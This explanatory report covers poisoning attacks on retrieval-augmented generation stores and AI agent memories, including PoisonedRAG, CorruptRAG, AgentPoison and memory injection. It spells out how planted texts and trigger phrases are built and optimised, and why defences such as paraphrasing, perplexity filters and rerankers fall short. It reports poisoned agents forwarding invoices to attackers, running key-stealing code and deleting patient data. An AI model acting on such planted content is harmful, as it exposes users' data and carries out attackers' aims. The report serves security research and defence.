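# Poisoning the Retrieved Documents and Stored Memories of AI Agents, and the Case for Guarding What Gets Written

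## How do AI systems use stored text, and what does it mean to poison it?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers using its weights, which were fixed by training, and its context, which is the text it is given at that moment. Training is slow and expensive, and it stops at some date, so developers attach a store of text to the model and have software copy the relevant parts into the context when a question arrives. If the store holds documents, such as Wikipedia pages or a company's files, this is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If it holds notes the system saved from its own earlier work, it is usually called agent memory. An agent is a model that can use tools (send email, run code, browse the web) as well as write replies.

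Poisoning such a store means planting entries in it so that the system later says or does what the attacker wants. An entry may be a false fact, an invented user preference or a record of something that never happened. The attack does not change the model itself, and the person who asks the question has done nothing wrong.

### One question to a RAG system

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a study of planted documents, divides a RAG system's work into two steps, retrieval and answer generation. Suppose someone asks who runs OpenAI, and the store is one of the collections used in the study, 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia.

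A program known as an encoder turns each text into an embedding vector. This is a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates: texts about similar things land near one another. When the question Q arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector as well. The retriever then gives every text T in the store a score,

score(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and for stored texts, and Sim measures how close two vectors lie. One common choice for Sim is the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Another is cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their direction counts. The retriever keeps the k texts with the highest scores, the "top k". Zou and colleagues mostly set k to 5.

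In the second step, the software pastes those five texts, and none of the other 2,681,463, into the prompt along with the question and a standing instruction. The model then writes its answer.

The basic design selects texts only by a score for how close they are to the question. The score does not depend on whether a text is true or who wrote it. Many real systems add stages that re-rank or filter the results.

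### One memory across two sessions

Unlike a plain RAG system, an agent with memory adds to its own store. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for poisoned memories, describes the agent as repeating a cycle of retrieving, interacting and writing. The paper's example, an email about invoices, spans two sessions.

In the first session, the user asks the agent to handle some email. One message contains a passage that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices also sent to a certain address. The agent reads the message, finishes its task and replies. When the session ends, the software sends the memory system a record of the request, the agent's messages, its tool calls, the tool results and the final reply. Memory systems rarely store the whole record. They extract facts from it, rewrite it, or link it to older notes. In this case, the system keeps only one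 line, stating that the user wants invoices forwarded.

The second session may come weeks later, in a new context that doesn't contain the email. The user asks the agent to send a customer an invoice. The system uses that request to search its memory, finds the supposed preference and places it ahead of the request in the context. The agent then sends the invoice to the customer and a copy to the attacker. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent tricked by the email might leak only one invoice if it had no memory, but may leak all the later ones too if it has one.

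A little notation makes the moving parts easier to keep apart. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, write a memory system as a triple (S, W, R). S is the store. W is the write function, which turns what is in the context into an update of the store. R is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. Let U be the input to the first session, U′ the input to a later one, and G the model that generates the reply y. The two sessions then take the form that Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, give them, with S for the store:

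S′ = S ∪ W(U, S)

y = G(U′, R(U′, S′))

In their study, the attacker controls only part of U, a document that the user opens, and never sees the store or U′. The system's own routine writes the attacker's content to the store.

Both functions can take many forms. Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which W can add text to the store. The union sign is also a simplification. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes a step called evolution, in which the system merges duplicate entries, resolves conflicts and discards what looks useless. This step can delete or reword a planted entry.

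For R, Pulipaka and colleagues tested three designs that resemble those in commercial assistants. One ranks memories by similarity and takes the top few, as in RAG. Another uses a separate model to pick out the relevant memories. The third puts every memory into the context. Agents vary in the same way. Of the two agent systems that Dash and colleagues attacked, HERMES copies its memory into its standing instructions at the start of each session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. When a system loads all its memories, an attacker doesn't need to get the poisoned one retrieved.

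What the entries contain matters too, because it determines what a false one can do. Dash and colleagues set aside short-term memory, which ends with the session, and divide the long-term kind into three types:

- **Factual memory** holds statements about the user or the world, such as preferences and policies. A false entry might record that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication.
- **Experience memory** holds past tasks and how they went. The agents that Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, attacked store each query with the reasoning that followed it, then fetch the three to five most similar records as worked examples for a new query. The model imitates them, so a record of bad reasoning breeds more of it.
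- **Procedural memory** holds sequences of steps that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. Dash and colleagues consider it the higher-impact target, since a procedure directly governs what the agent does.

Hu and colleagues note that RAG and agent memory share much of their machinery, and that researchers have described some systems as both. Historically, though, RAG has read from sources that somebody else maintains, while agent memory has grown out of the agent's own interactions. An attacker who wants to poison a document store must therefore get a text into the collection, for instance by editing a Wikipedia page, while one who wants to poison a memory must get the agent to write the text down.

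### How poisoning differs from its neighbours

Prompt injection means placing an instruction in text that a model will read, so that the model follows whoever wrote the text instead of its user. Dash and colleagues distinguish this from memory poisoning, which needs only one successful write rather than a payload in the active context each time.

That distinction is right but slightly too simple, because a poisoned memory must also be in the context to have an effect. The difference is that the system itself retrieves the poisoned entry from a place it treats as its own knowledge, perhaps long after the attacker has left. The two attacks can also be stages of one operation, since attackers often plant poison by injecting a command to remember something. But some poison contains no command and reads like an ordinary fact. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security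 in LLM Agents*, conclude that a detector that examines a single turn cannot observe both the planting and the harm, because the planting is over before the harm begins.

Poisoning stored text differs from poisoning training data, in which the attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from and so changes its weights. Zou and colleagues observe that poisoning the training data is hard to do to a model that a company such as Google or Meta has trained and released. Poisoned stored text leaves the weights unchanged. According to Dong and colleagues, memory records act only at inference, as examples in the model's context while it answers. (Some systems do write memories into the weights, but Hu and colleagues find that separate, readable entries are far more common.) The same model behaves normally when given a clean store. An operator who finds the bad entry can delete it without retraining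 the model, although summaries and later notes that the system derived from it may survive.

### Three links, and what "success" means

Every attack of this kind succeeds only if the poisoned text gets written into the store, the system retrieves it at the right moment, and it then changes what the system says or does.

Two of the weaker attacks that Zou and colleagues ran for comparison show that planted text rarely works unless it is both retrieved and able to steer the model's answer. In one, the planted text was only the target question. The retriever fetched it every time because it matched the question exactly, but the model (Google's PaLM 2) gave the attacker's answer in just 3% of cases. In the other, an algorithm tuned the text to force the attacker's answer but not to be retrieved. That text never reached the top five results, and the attack succeeded in 2% of cases.

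Retrieval also depends heavily on the later conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues tested memories meant to sway an assistant's replies. The separate model that selects memories picked the planted entry for 90–95% of related queries but only 3–8% of unrelated ones.

The probabilities along the chain multiply:

P(end to end) = P(written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(acted on, given retrieved).

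Pulipaka and colleagues tested attacks aimed at agent actions on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the model managed its own memory, it wrote the planted entry in 6.5% of attempts. To study the later steps, the researchers then placed poisoned entries in memory themselves. On related tasks, the agent retrieved these entries 94% of the time, and the retrieved entries changed its behaviour in 60% of cases. The product of the three rates is a little under 4%, so the 60% figure alone would overstate how often the whole attack succeeds.

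The literature has no settled vocabulary for the steps of a poisoning attack, and "attack success rate" (ASR) can refer to almost any of them. For instance, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports an average success rate of 98% for its GhostWriter attack, where success means that the payload reached memory. Activation, the later effect on the agent, averaged 60%.

This report distinguishes two success rates. **Write success** is the share of attempts in which the poison reaches the store. **End-to-end success** is the share of attempts in which the system does or says what the attacker wanted. The published terms correspond to these rates as follows.

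| Work | Its term | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Attack success rate (ASR) | Write success |
| Dash and colleagues | Retrieval success rate (RSR) | Changed behaviour, given a successful write |
| Yang and colleagues | Insertion success rate (ISR) | Write success, including partial or reworded copies |
| Yang and colleagues | Retrieval success rate (RSR) | Later sessions that retrieve the poison, whatever happens next |
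| Dong and colleagues | Inject success rate (ISR) | Write success |
| Dong and colleagues | Attack success rate (ASR) | End-to-end success |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Adversarial usage rate (AUR) | Changed behaviour, given retrieval |
| Zou and colleagues | Attack success rate (ASR) | Attacker's answer given, with the poison already in the store |

The same abbreviation can thus refer to retrieval in one benchmark and to behaviour in another. A headline success rate can be much higher than the rate for the full attack, from writing an entry to changing behaviour. For one class of attack on OpenClaw, Dash and colleagues report that 67.89% of attempts wrote an entry, but the entry affected later behaviour in only 13.79% of those cases, so about 9% of attempts succeeded end to end. For the same class of attack on HERMES, the end-to-end rate was about 70%.

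Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) measure success in three ways for AgentPoison, an attack that plants false examples in an agent's store. On average, all the retrieved examples were poisoned in 81.2% of tests. When retrieval succeeded, the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The final harm, such as a collision for a driving agent, occurred in 62.6% of tests. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches only the retrieval figure. The final figure is higher than the product of the other two, which is about 48%. This may be partly because the retrieval measure counts a test only if every retrieved example is poisoned. A partly poisoned set can therefore cause harm without counting as a successful retrieval.

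Even success rates with the same name can be hard to compare, because their denominators may differ. Yang and colleagues measure later behaviour both as the share of runs in which the poison affects at least one later task and as the share of all later tasks it affects. A run with twenty later tasks, one of them affected, scores 100% on the first measure and 5% on the second. Lin and colleagues warn that the success rates in their table of attacks are not directly comparable. One entry, InjecMEM, succeeded in 76.6% of cases where retrieval had worked, but in 35.6% when success also required retrieval to work.

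## How can five planted texts control an answer drawn from millions?

A RAG system answers from only the top k texts it retrieves, so an attacker who can guess a question needs only to fill most of those k places with texts that point to the wrong answer, however large the store is. Zou and colleagues designed the PoisonedRAG attack to do this, and later attacks on document stores reuse its basic construction.

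### The attacker's problem

The attacker picks target questions Q_1, …, Q_M, chooses a false target answer R_i for each question Q_i, and adds N texts per question to the store D. The study assumes that the attacker can't read the store and can't inspect or query the model. In the black-box setting, the attacker can't inspect or query the retriever either. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a product uses a retriever that anyone can download.

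Zou and colleagues argue that planting texts in Wikipedia is feasible, citing a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. The attacker must also know roughly what people will ask, unlike in AgentPoison, where a trigger phrase activates the planted examples.

Let Γ stand for all the planted texts, and E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ) for the k texts that the retriever picks from the poisoned store. The attacker wants to solve

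max over Γ of (1/M) · Σ_i 1[LLM(Q_i; E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ)) = R_i].

The term in the sum is 1 if the model gives the target answer to question i and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the share of target questions on which the attack works. The usual way to solve such a problem is to follow gradients, adjusting the texts a little at a time in whichever direction helps. Computing those gradients would require the model's parameters and the contents of the store, neither of which this attacker has.

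Zou and colleagues therefore replace the problem with two conditions that each planted text P should meet for its question Q and target answer R:

- **Retrieval condition:** P is among the k texts that the retriever picks for Q.
- **Generation condition:** the model answers R when P is the only text in its context.

The generation condition approximates the attacker's goal. In practice, P will often appear in the context alongside legitimate texts, and the authors reason that a text that produces the false answer on its own is more likely to produce it there too.

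### Why each text has two parts

The two conditions can conflict. As the earlier comparison showed, a bare copy of the question is easy to retrieve but rarely works, while a persuasive false passage may not resemble the question closely enough to reach the top five. PoisonedRAG gives each job to a separate piece of text:

P = S ⊕ I,

where ⊕ means joining two texts end to end. S gets the text retrieved, and I supplies the false answer.

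The attacker makes I first, by asking a language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) for a passage of about 30 words that would lead a reader to the target answer. When the question was who runs OpenAI and the target answer was Tim Cook, GPT-4 wrote what looks like a short news item about Cook leaving Apple for a new job. To test the passage, the attacker gives it to a model as the only context and asks the question. If the model doesn't give the target answer, the attacker generates another passage, up to 50 tries. This took an average of 1.2 to 2.7 queries per text, depending on the dataset.

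In the black-box setting, S is the target question, so P = Q ⊕ I. The attacker knows nothing about the retriever, but can safely assume that a question will score as very similar to itself. Adding the question also doesn't harm the passage that follows.

With the retriever's parameters, the attacker can search for something better:

S = argmax over S′ of Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I)).

S is the opening that brings the vector of the whole planted text closest to the vector of the question. The search for S starts from the question and swaps words using HotFlip, an existing method that uses gradients to find the most useful replacements. This takes about 26 seconds per text and tends to turn the question into a jumble of loosely related words.

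### What the attack achieved

The researchers ran the attack on three standard question-answering datasets, each with its own store of texts. Natural Questions uses the Wikipedia store of 2,681,468 texts already described, HotpotQA uses another Wikipedia store of 5,233,329, and MS-MARCO uses 8,841,823 texts from web pages. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each dataset, ten at a time, and planted five texts per question. Without an attack, the system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of these questions correctly, respectively.

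With PaLM 2, the black-box attack produced the target answer for 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across all eight models tested, including GPT-4 and several versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, black-box success ranged from 88% to 99%. These rates apply only once the poisoned texts are in the store.

An attack counted as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply. This test can slightly overstate the attack's success. For one question about *The Phantom of the Opera*, GPT-4 replied that John Williams wrote the music in an alternate universe but that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in ours, and the automatic check counted this as a success. When the authors read the replies themselves, the success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2.

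Knowing the retriever's parameters helped the attacker surprisingly little. With PaLM 2, white-box attacks succeeded 97%, 94% and 90% of the time on the three datasets, no better than black-box attacks on any of them. The optimised texts were retrieved more reliably on two of the datasets, but Zou and colleagues suspect that the word swaps slightly damaged the meaning, and that an intact question helps the model connect the passage to what the user asked.

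How much S contributes depends on the questions. On Natural Questions, using I without S succeeded 69% of the time, because the retriever found only about half of the planted texts. On HotpotQA, it succeeded every time. HotpotQA's questions are longer and more specific, so a passage that answers one may already repeat much of its wording. Planting a command to give the target answer, along with the question to help retrieval, worked less often than planting false passages on all three datasets, at 62%, 93% and 71%.

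### The arithmetic of a tiny poison rate

Five planted texts in a store of 2,681,473 are about 0.00019% of the total. Targeting ten questions at once takes 50 planted texts, which is still under 0.002%. If the system fetched five texts at random, it would find a planted one about once in every 107,000 questions. In the experiment, planted texts made up 96% of those fetched for the target questions, or 4.8 out of five on average.

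Five planted texts can control the answer because the system retrieves only the texts with the highest scores. Suppose the clean texts, ranked by their similarity to the question, have scores c_1 ≥ c_2 ≥ c_3 ≥ .... A single planted text enters the top k if its score is higher than c_k. When k is 5, five planted texts take every place if they all score higher than c_1. The size of the store doesn't appear in either condition. Adding a million articles about other subjects changes nothing, because their scores are too low to reach the top k.

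Zou and colleagues also tested a store of 21,015,324 texts made from a full copy of English Wikipedia. The poison rate per question fell to about 0.00002%, roughly an eighth of the earlier rate, but success on the Natural Questions targets fell only from 97% to 95%.

However, planted texts rarely affect answers to questions they don't target. In the black-box setting, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of the answers changed. An operator who tests a poisoned system on ordinary questions would probably not notice the poisoning.

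What does matter is how many of the retrieved texts are planted. To measure this, the researchers fixed the number of planted texts among the five and recorded how often the model gave the target answer. These are the black-box results:

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
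| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Two planted texts usually determine the answer even alongside three clean ones, so the model evidently isn't taking a majority vote. One likely reason is that many clean texts are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the top five texts an unpoisoned system retrieved for each of 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. For most questions, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer. Two planted texts may therefore compete with only one or two that support it.

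The same logic explains how success varies with N, the number of texts planted, and k, the number retrieved. With k at 5, success rises as the attacker plants more texts, then levels off at five because the system retrieves no more than that. If k exceeds N, clean texts fill the remaining places and success falls. With five planted texts, raising k from 5 to 50 reduces their share of the context to about 10% and lowers success on HotpotQA from 99% to 41%, even though the store and its poison rate are unchanged.

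### Why the first defences fell short

On these figures, retrieving 50 texts was the most effective of the four defences in the study. But the attacker still controlled two answers in five, and could respond by planting more texts. Retrieving more texts also means that every question takes more computation to process.

The second defence rewords the question before searching, so that texts written for the original wording might no longer match. GPT-4 produced five paraphrases of each question. The black-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The drop is modest because encoders are built to place sentences with the same meaning close together. A paraphrase different enough to miss the planted texts could also miss the legitimate ones.

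The third defence looks for unnatural writing by measuring perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text. Garbled text usually scores high, but a black-box planted text is an ordinary question followed by fluent prose from GPT-4. Any threshold strict enough to catch most of the planted texts also rejected a large share of the clean ones. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) later tested a perplexity filter on the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions, and with a threshold meant to reject only about 1% of clean texts, the filter missed every planted one.

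The last defence deletes exact duplicates. It had no effect on the attack's success because GPT-4 writes a different passage each time.

More elaborate RAG designs helped somewhat. Self-RAG trains the model to judge the texts it retrieves, and CRAG uses a separate evaluator to check their relevance. Black-box attacks on Natural Questions succeeded 77% of the time against Self-RAG and 78% against CRAG. Neither design addresses the problem well, because the planted texts are relevant but false.

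The copied question may be easier to detect, since few honest documents open with the exact words a user is about to type. Kumar and Sahaym found that many published defences have benefited from this, perhaps without their designers realising it. Of the 21 evaluations they surveyed, at least eight used poison that contained the target question word for word. When they deleted the question from the original PoisonedRAG texts and changed nothing else, the share of planted texts that got past RAGuard, a filter that checks retrieved texts one by one, rose from 19% to 76%.

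The deletion did little to weaken the attack in their test, where the retriever still found 93% of the shortened texts. When Zou and colleagues used I alone on Natural Questions, the retriever found only about half, so the effect of leaving out the question evidently depends on the retrieval set-up. A defender still can't count on the attacker to include the question.

### One text instead of five

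Zhang and colleagues object that PoisonedRAG is impractical because its planted texts must outnumber the texts that support the correct answer. Planting several texts per question takes more work and is easier for a defender to notice. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, plants only one text per question.

The objection is somewhat overstated. A single PoisonedRAG text among five succeeded about half the time in the table above, and 69% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' own tests on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. CorruptRAG improved the generation half of the attack.

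The planted text again begins with the target question. It then mentions the correct answer, dismisses it as outdated, and presents the false answer as the one that the latest information supports. The accurate texts in the context no longer count as evidence against the planted one, because it has already explained why they disagree. The attack exploits language models' tendency to trust recent information. The attacker must know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand.

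This version, CorruptRAG-AS, uses a fixed template. A second version, CorruptRAG-AK, has a language model rewrite the templated text as a coherent passage of about 30 words, so that it can also affect answers to related questions. In the paper's example, a templated text claims that we live in the 19th century. It can corrupt the system's answer when someone asks which century this is, but not when someone asks whether we are living in the 19th century. The rewritten text is meant to corrupt both answers.

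With one planted text per question and GPT-4o-mini as the model, CorruptRAG-AS succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions targets and CorruptRAG-AK on 95%. Across three datasets and four OpenAI models, the two versions succeeded on 84% to 98% of targets, compared with 52% to 83% for black-box PoisonedRAG when it was also limited to one text. The retriever found nearly all the planted texts in both cases, so the improvement came from the texts' content.

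CorruptRAG also shows that the share of planted texts in the top k doesn't always decide the outcome. Its success rate stayed about the same as the number of retrieved texts rose from 5 to 30, even though the planted text was then only one of 30. The share matters most when the planted text merely contradicts the others, because a text that gives the model a reason to disregard the others can determine the answer even when heavily outnumbered.

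The same property weakens the obvious defences. Zhang and colleagues tested a strengthened version of one defence, retrieving more texts, which cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14% but CorruptRAG-AS's only from 97% to 80%. They also asked a language model to detect the attacks. It caught 95% of planted commands and wrongly flagged 1% of clean inputs. Against CorruptRAG, it caught 10% of attacks and wrongly flagged 20% of clean inputs, so it was more likely to reject a clean input than a poisoned one. CorruptRAG's texts contain no commands to detect, and they read like corrections to an out-of-date page, which are common in legitimate documents.

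### Would the planted text ever come up?

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) examines whether a single harmful text would ever be retrieved from among realistic documents when users ask natural questions. Many studies of planted commands assume that the harmful text has already reached the model's context.

They used 11 public collections, covering subjects from finance to medicine, with 100 questions from each. Their planted text was a command to answer "Yes" whatever the question. On its own, it never reached the top five in any collection. PoisonedRAG's black-box method, which copies the user's question in front of the planted text, helped only modestly. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, it worked for about 20% of questions. They conclude that such tricks "barely succeed in retrieval".

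That conclusion holds for their planted text better than for PoisonedRAG's. A command to say "Yes" has nothing to do with the user's question, so it moves the vector of the combined text away from the question's vector. A false passage on the same subject as the question in front of it keeps the two vectors close. In an appendix, Chang and colleagues repeated the PoisonedRAG experiment with just one planted text per question, and the copied question brought it into the top five for 99% of Natural Questions, 97% of MS-MARCO and 100% of HotpotQA targets. The retrieval barrier is real, but it mainly protects against planted text that is off topic, rather than plausible lies about the question's subject.

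Having described the barrier, the authors found a cheap way over it. Their attack puts a short optimised prefix, ten tokens long by default (a token is a word or piece of a word), in front of whatever the attacker wants retrieved. To find the prefix, it uses the cross-entropy method, an older technique for searching large spaces by repeated sampling:

1. Start with every token in the vocabulary equally likely at each of the ten positions.
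2. Draw 5,000 random prefixes, attach each one to the planted text, and use the embedding model to measure how similar the result is to the target question.
3. Keep the best-scoring 20%.
4. Make the tokens in those prefixes more likely at their positions, then draw again.

Step 4 updates the probability of token v at position i by the rule

p_i(v) ← (1 − α) · p_i(v) + α · p̂_i(v),

where p̂_i(v) is the share of the kept prefixes that have v at that position, and α, set to 0.55, controls how far each round moves the probabilities. The search runs for up to 30 rounds, or 150,000 calls to the embedding model. With OpenAI's smaller embedding model, that costs about $0.21 per target question.

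With a ten-token prefix, the retriever placed the planted command in its top five for 94% of questions on average across the 11 collections. The average was 28% with three tokens and 63% with five. With ten tokens, the rate ranged from 74% on MS-MARCO to 100% on five collections. On a collection of financial questions, the researchers tried eight embedding models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba, and the success rate was between 90% and 100% with each.

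Their results also support the arithmetic above. The size of a collection had no visible effect on how well the attack worked. It succeeded on 99.8% of questions against FEVER, which has 5.4 million documents, and on 78% against the much smaller ArguAna. They attribute the difference to what they call corpus competition, the similarity score of the fifth-best clean document (c_5 in the notation used earlier). On MS-MARCO, this score averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. Poisoning is harder when the store already holds several good documents about a question, so obscure topics are probably the easiest targets.

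Chang and colleagues then tested whole agents on real emails from the Enron corpus, with one malicious email per question. Agents often rephrase a request before they search, which makes it harder for a planted email to match. With GPT-4o, the copied question still brought the email into the top five results every time in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, where the email was meant to spread itself through the agent's replies, it did so in only 56% of cases. The optimised prefix worked every time in all five tasks.

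Retrieval didn't always lead to harm. A single GPT-4o agent ran the attacker's code, which stole a private login key, in at most 4% of trials. In a team of GPT-4o agents, the rate reached 80% when the email contained both the prefix and the question. The authors suggest this is because the agent running the code sees only a request from a trusted teammate, not the email behind it.

"Black-box" is a weaker claim here than in PoisonedRAG. PoisonedRAG's black-box attacker can't query the retriever at all, while this one queries the retriever's embedding model up to 150,000 times and so has to know or guess which model the target uses. The attack can fail if the guess is wrong; prefixes tuned on one small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's. The prefixes also have higher perplexity than normal text, although repeating the planted text can hide this.

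The paper leaves out rerankers, which many real systems use. A reranker is a second model that reads each of the retriever's candidates together with the question, which is slower but more accurate than comparing vectors. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested one trained only on clean data. They also added the user's question to every candidate, so that a planted copy of it gave no advantage. On Natural Questions, black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 73% to 35% and CorruptRAG-AS from 86% to 3%. CorruptRAG-AK, the version that reads as coherent prose, held up better than CorruptRAG-AS, at 27%.

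The reranker seems to penalise texts that look stitched together, but an attacker can write more smoothly. The same researchers later built an attack that does this. A language model writes a focused passage in the style of an encyclopaedia, and the attack then alters about 1% of the text to raise its score with the reranker. They report that the attack remains effective with only one planted document.

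## How can a planted memory stay hidden until a chosen phrase appears?

The attacks on document stores in the previous section work only if the attacker guesses a question. AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues' attack on agents' stores, depends on a phrase instead. The attacker plants a few entries that ordinary requests are unlikely to retrieve. When a request contains the phrase, whatever else it is about, the agent retrieves those entries and copies the behaviour they show. Security researchers call this kind of attack a backdoor and the phrase that activates it a trigger.

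### How the phrase finds the poison

The memory store holds key-value pairs, typically records of past tasks. The key is a request, and the value is how the agent handled it. A single encoder, f, turns both the keys and each new request into vectors. The model then receives K worked examples, which are the pairs whose keys are closest to the new request.

The planted pairs have the same form, except that each key is an ordinary request with the trigger t inserted. Write q ⊕ t for a request q with the trigger placed somewhere in it, D for the clean store, A(t) for the planted pairs, and E(q; D ∪ A(t)) for the K pairs that q retrieves. The attacker has two goals. The first is that the agent takes a harmful action a_m whenever the trigger is present, so the attacker wants to maximise

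mean over q of 1[LLM(q ⊕ t; E(q ⊕ t; D ∪ A(t))) = a_m].

The second is that the agent takes its normal action a_b whenever the trigger is absent, so the attacker also wants to maximise

mean over q of 1[LLM(q; E(q; D ∪ A(t))) = a_b].

Most phrases can't achieve both, because adding a few words to a long request usually moves its vector only slightly. Requests that contain the phrase therefore stay scattered among clean memories about the same subjects. Chen and colleagues look for a phrase that moves every request into the same remote region of embedding space. The only keys in that region are the planted ones, which land there because they contain the same phrase. In PoisonedRAG, by contrast, the attacker places the poison close to the question.

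*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) measured this movement in a separate reproduction with 1,000 synthetic memories. Adding the trigger raised the cosine similarity between requests and planted entries from about 0.45 to 0.78, and the share of requests that retrieved a planted entry from 25% to 100%. The poison in this version was not fully dormant, since a quarter of the targeted requests retrieved it without the trigger.

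### Searching for a trigger

To find a suitable phrase, Chen and colleagues sample J requests, q_1, …, q_J, and define four quantities to minimize, called losses.

- **Uniqueness** measures distance from the clean memories. An algorithm first groups the clean keys into N clusters with centres c_1, …, c_N. The loss is minus the average distance between the triggered requests and those centres: L_uni(t) = −(1/(N·J)) Σ_n Σ_j ‖f(q_j ⊕ t) − c_n‖.
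- **Compactness** measures how tightly the triggered requests gather around their own average vector, f̄(t): L_cpt(t) = (1/J) Σ_j ‖f(q_j ⊕ t) − f̄(t)‖.
- **Target generation** measures whether the retrieved poison works. It is minus the average probability that the model gives to the harmful action: L_tar(t) = −(1/J) Σ_j p(a_m | q_j ⊕ t, E(q_j ⊕ t; D ∪ A(t))).
- **Coherence** measures how badly a small language model, GPT-2, predicts each token w_i of the triggered request from the tokens before it: L_coh(t) = −(1/T) Σ_i log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}), where T is the number of tokens. This is the logarithm of perplexity, so a low value helps the request pass a perplexity filter.

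The search minimises L_uni(t) + λ · L_cpt(t), where λ sets the balance between the two geometric terms, uniqueness and compactness, while keeping L_tar and L_coh below fixed limits. Compactness alone could produce a tight cluster in the middle of the clean memories, so the search also includes uniqueness. It doesn't use uniqueness alone because the requests could then scatter across many remote places, and the attacker would need poison in each of them.

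Because a phrase is made of discrete tokens, the search improves it one token at a time, using the same kind of gradient-based replacement as HotFlip:

1. Ask a language model for several short strings that suit the agent's task, and use these as the starting triggers.
2. Pick a random token in each trigger and use the gradients of the two geometric losses to shortlist 500 replacements.
3. Sample 100 of these, favouring the ones that read naturally. Drop any that neither meet the limit on the target loss nor improve on the previous round.
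4. Keep the best few triggers and repeat, for up to 1,000 rounds.

The attacker doesn't train any model, but step 2 requires the encoder's parameters. The target loss requires the model's output probabilities, which a company may not reveal. In that case, the attacker can run the model repeatedly and count how often it chooses the harmful action.

### Three agents and their poison rates

The researchers attacked three agents. Agent-Driver plans a car's movements, ReAct answers multi-step questions using passages from Wikipedia, and EHRAgent writes code to work with hospital records. They tried to make the car stop suddenly, ReAct give a wrong or unhelpful answer, and EHRAgent delete a patient's data.

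| Agent | Entries in the store | Planted entries | Poison rate | Trigger length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 0.087% | 6 tokens |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | 5 tokens |
| Health records | 700 | 2 | 0.29% | 2 tokens |

Chen and colleagues give the poison rate as below 0.1%, which is true of the first two agents but not the third, EHRAgent. EHRAgent normally starts with only four memories. Nearly every attack succeeded against so few, so the researchers added 700 to make the test harder. A new agent with few memories may therefore be easier to attack than the main results suggest.

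To make the planted memories for the driving agent, the researchers took real examples in which stopping was the right decision and added the trigger phrase to the description of the situation. The model could then associate the phrase with stopping. Someone who checked whether each recorded action suited its situation would find nothing wrong, apart from an odd phrase. For the other two agents, the researchers also changed the recorded response.

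### What the 80% measures

The 80% success rate in the abstract by Chen and colleagues matches the rate of successful retrieval, not the rate of final harm, which averages 62.6%. The conference version of the abstract gives 80% as the average "on each agent", but even retrieval averages only 64% for question answering, compared with 81% for driving and 98% for health records. These retrieval figures are averages over two language models and two retrievers.

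Even 62.6% probably overstates what the poison did. The study compares AgentPoison with four other ways of choosing a trigger. GCG and AutoDAN come from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training. CPA is an earlier attack on document collections, and BadChain plants backdoors in worked examples. These are the averages across all 12 combinations of agent, model and retriever:

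| Attack | All retrieved entries poisoned | Final harm |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 39% |
| BadChain | 27% | 42% |
| AutoDAN | 48% | 44% |
| CPA | 58% | 49% |
| AgentPoison | 81% | 63% |

AgentPoison's lead is much larger on retrieval than on harm. GCG filled the results with poison only a fifth of the time, but its tests ended in "harm" two-fifths of the time.

The question-answering agent's scores suggest why. The final measure counts wrong or unhelpful answers, which this agent often gives without any attack. With Meta's LLaMA-3 and one of the retrievers, it answered only 51% of questions correctly with an unpoisoned store. In that set-up, BadChain filled the retrieved results with poison in just 1.2% of tests and never produced the target reasoning, but still scored 45.1% on final harm. AgentPoison scored 72.5%, and ordinary mistakes could account for about two-thirds of that.

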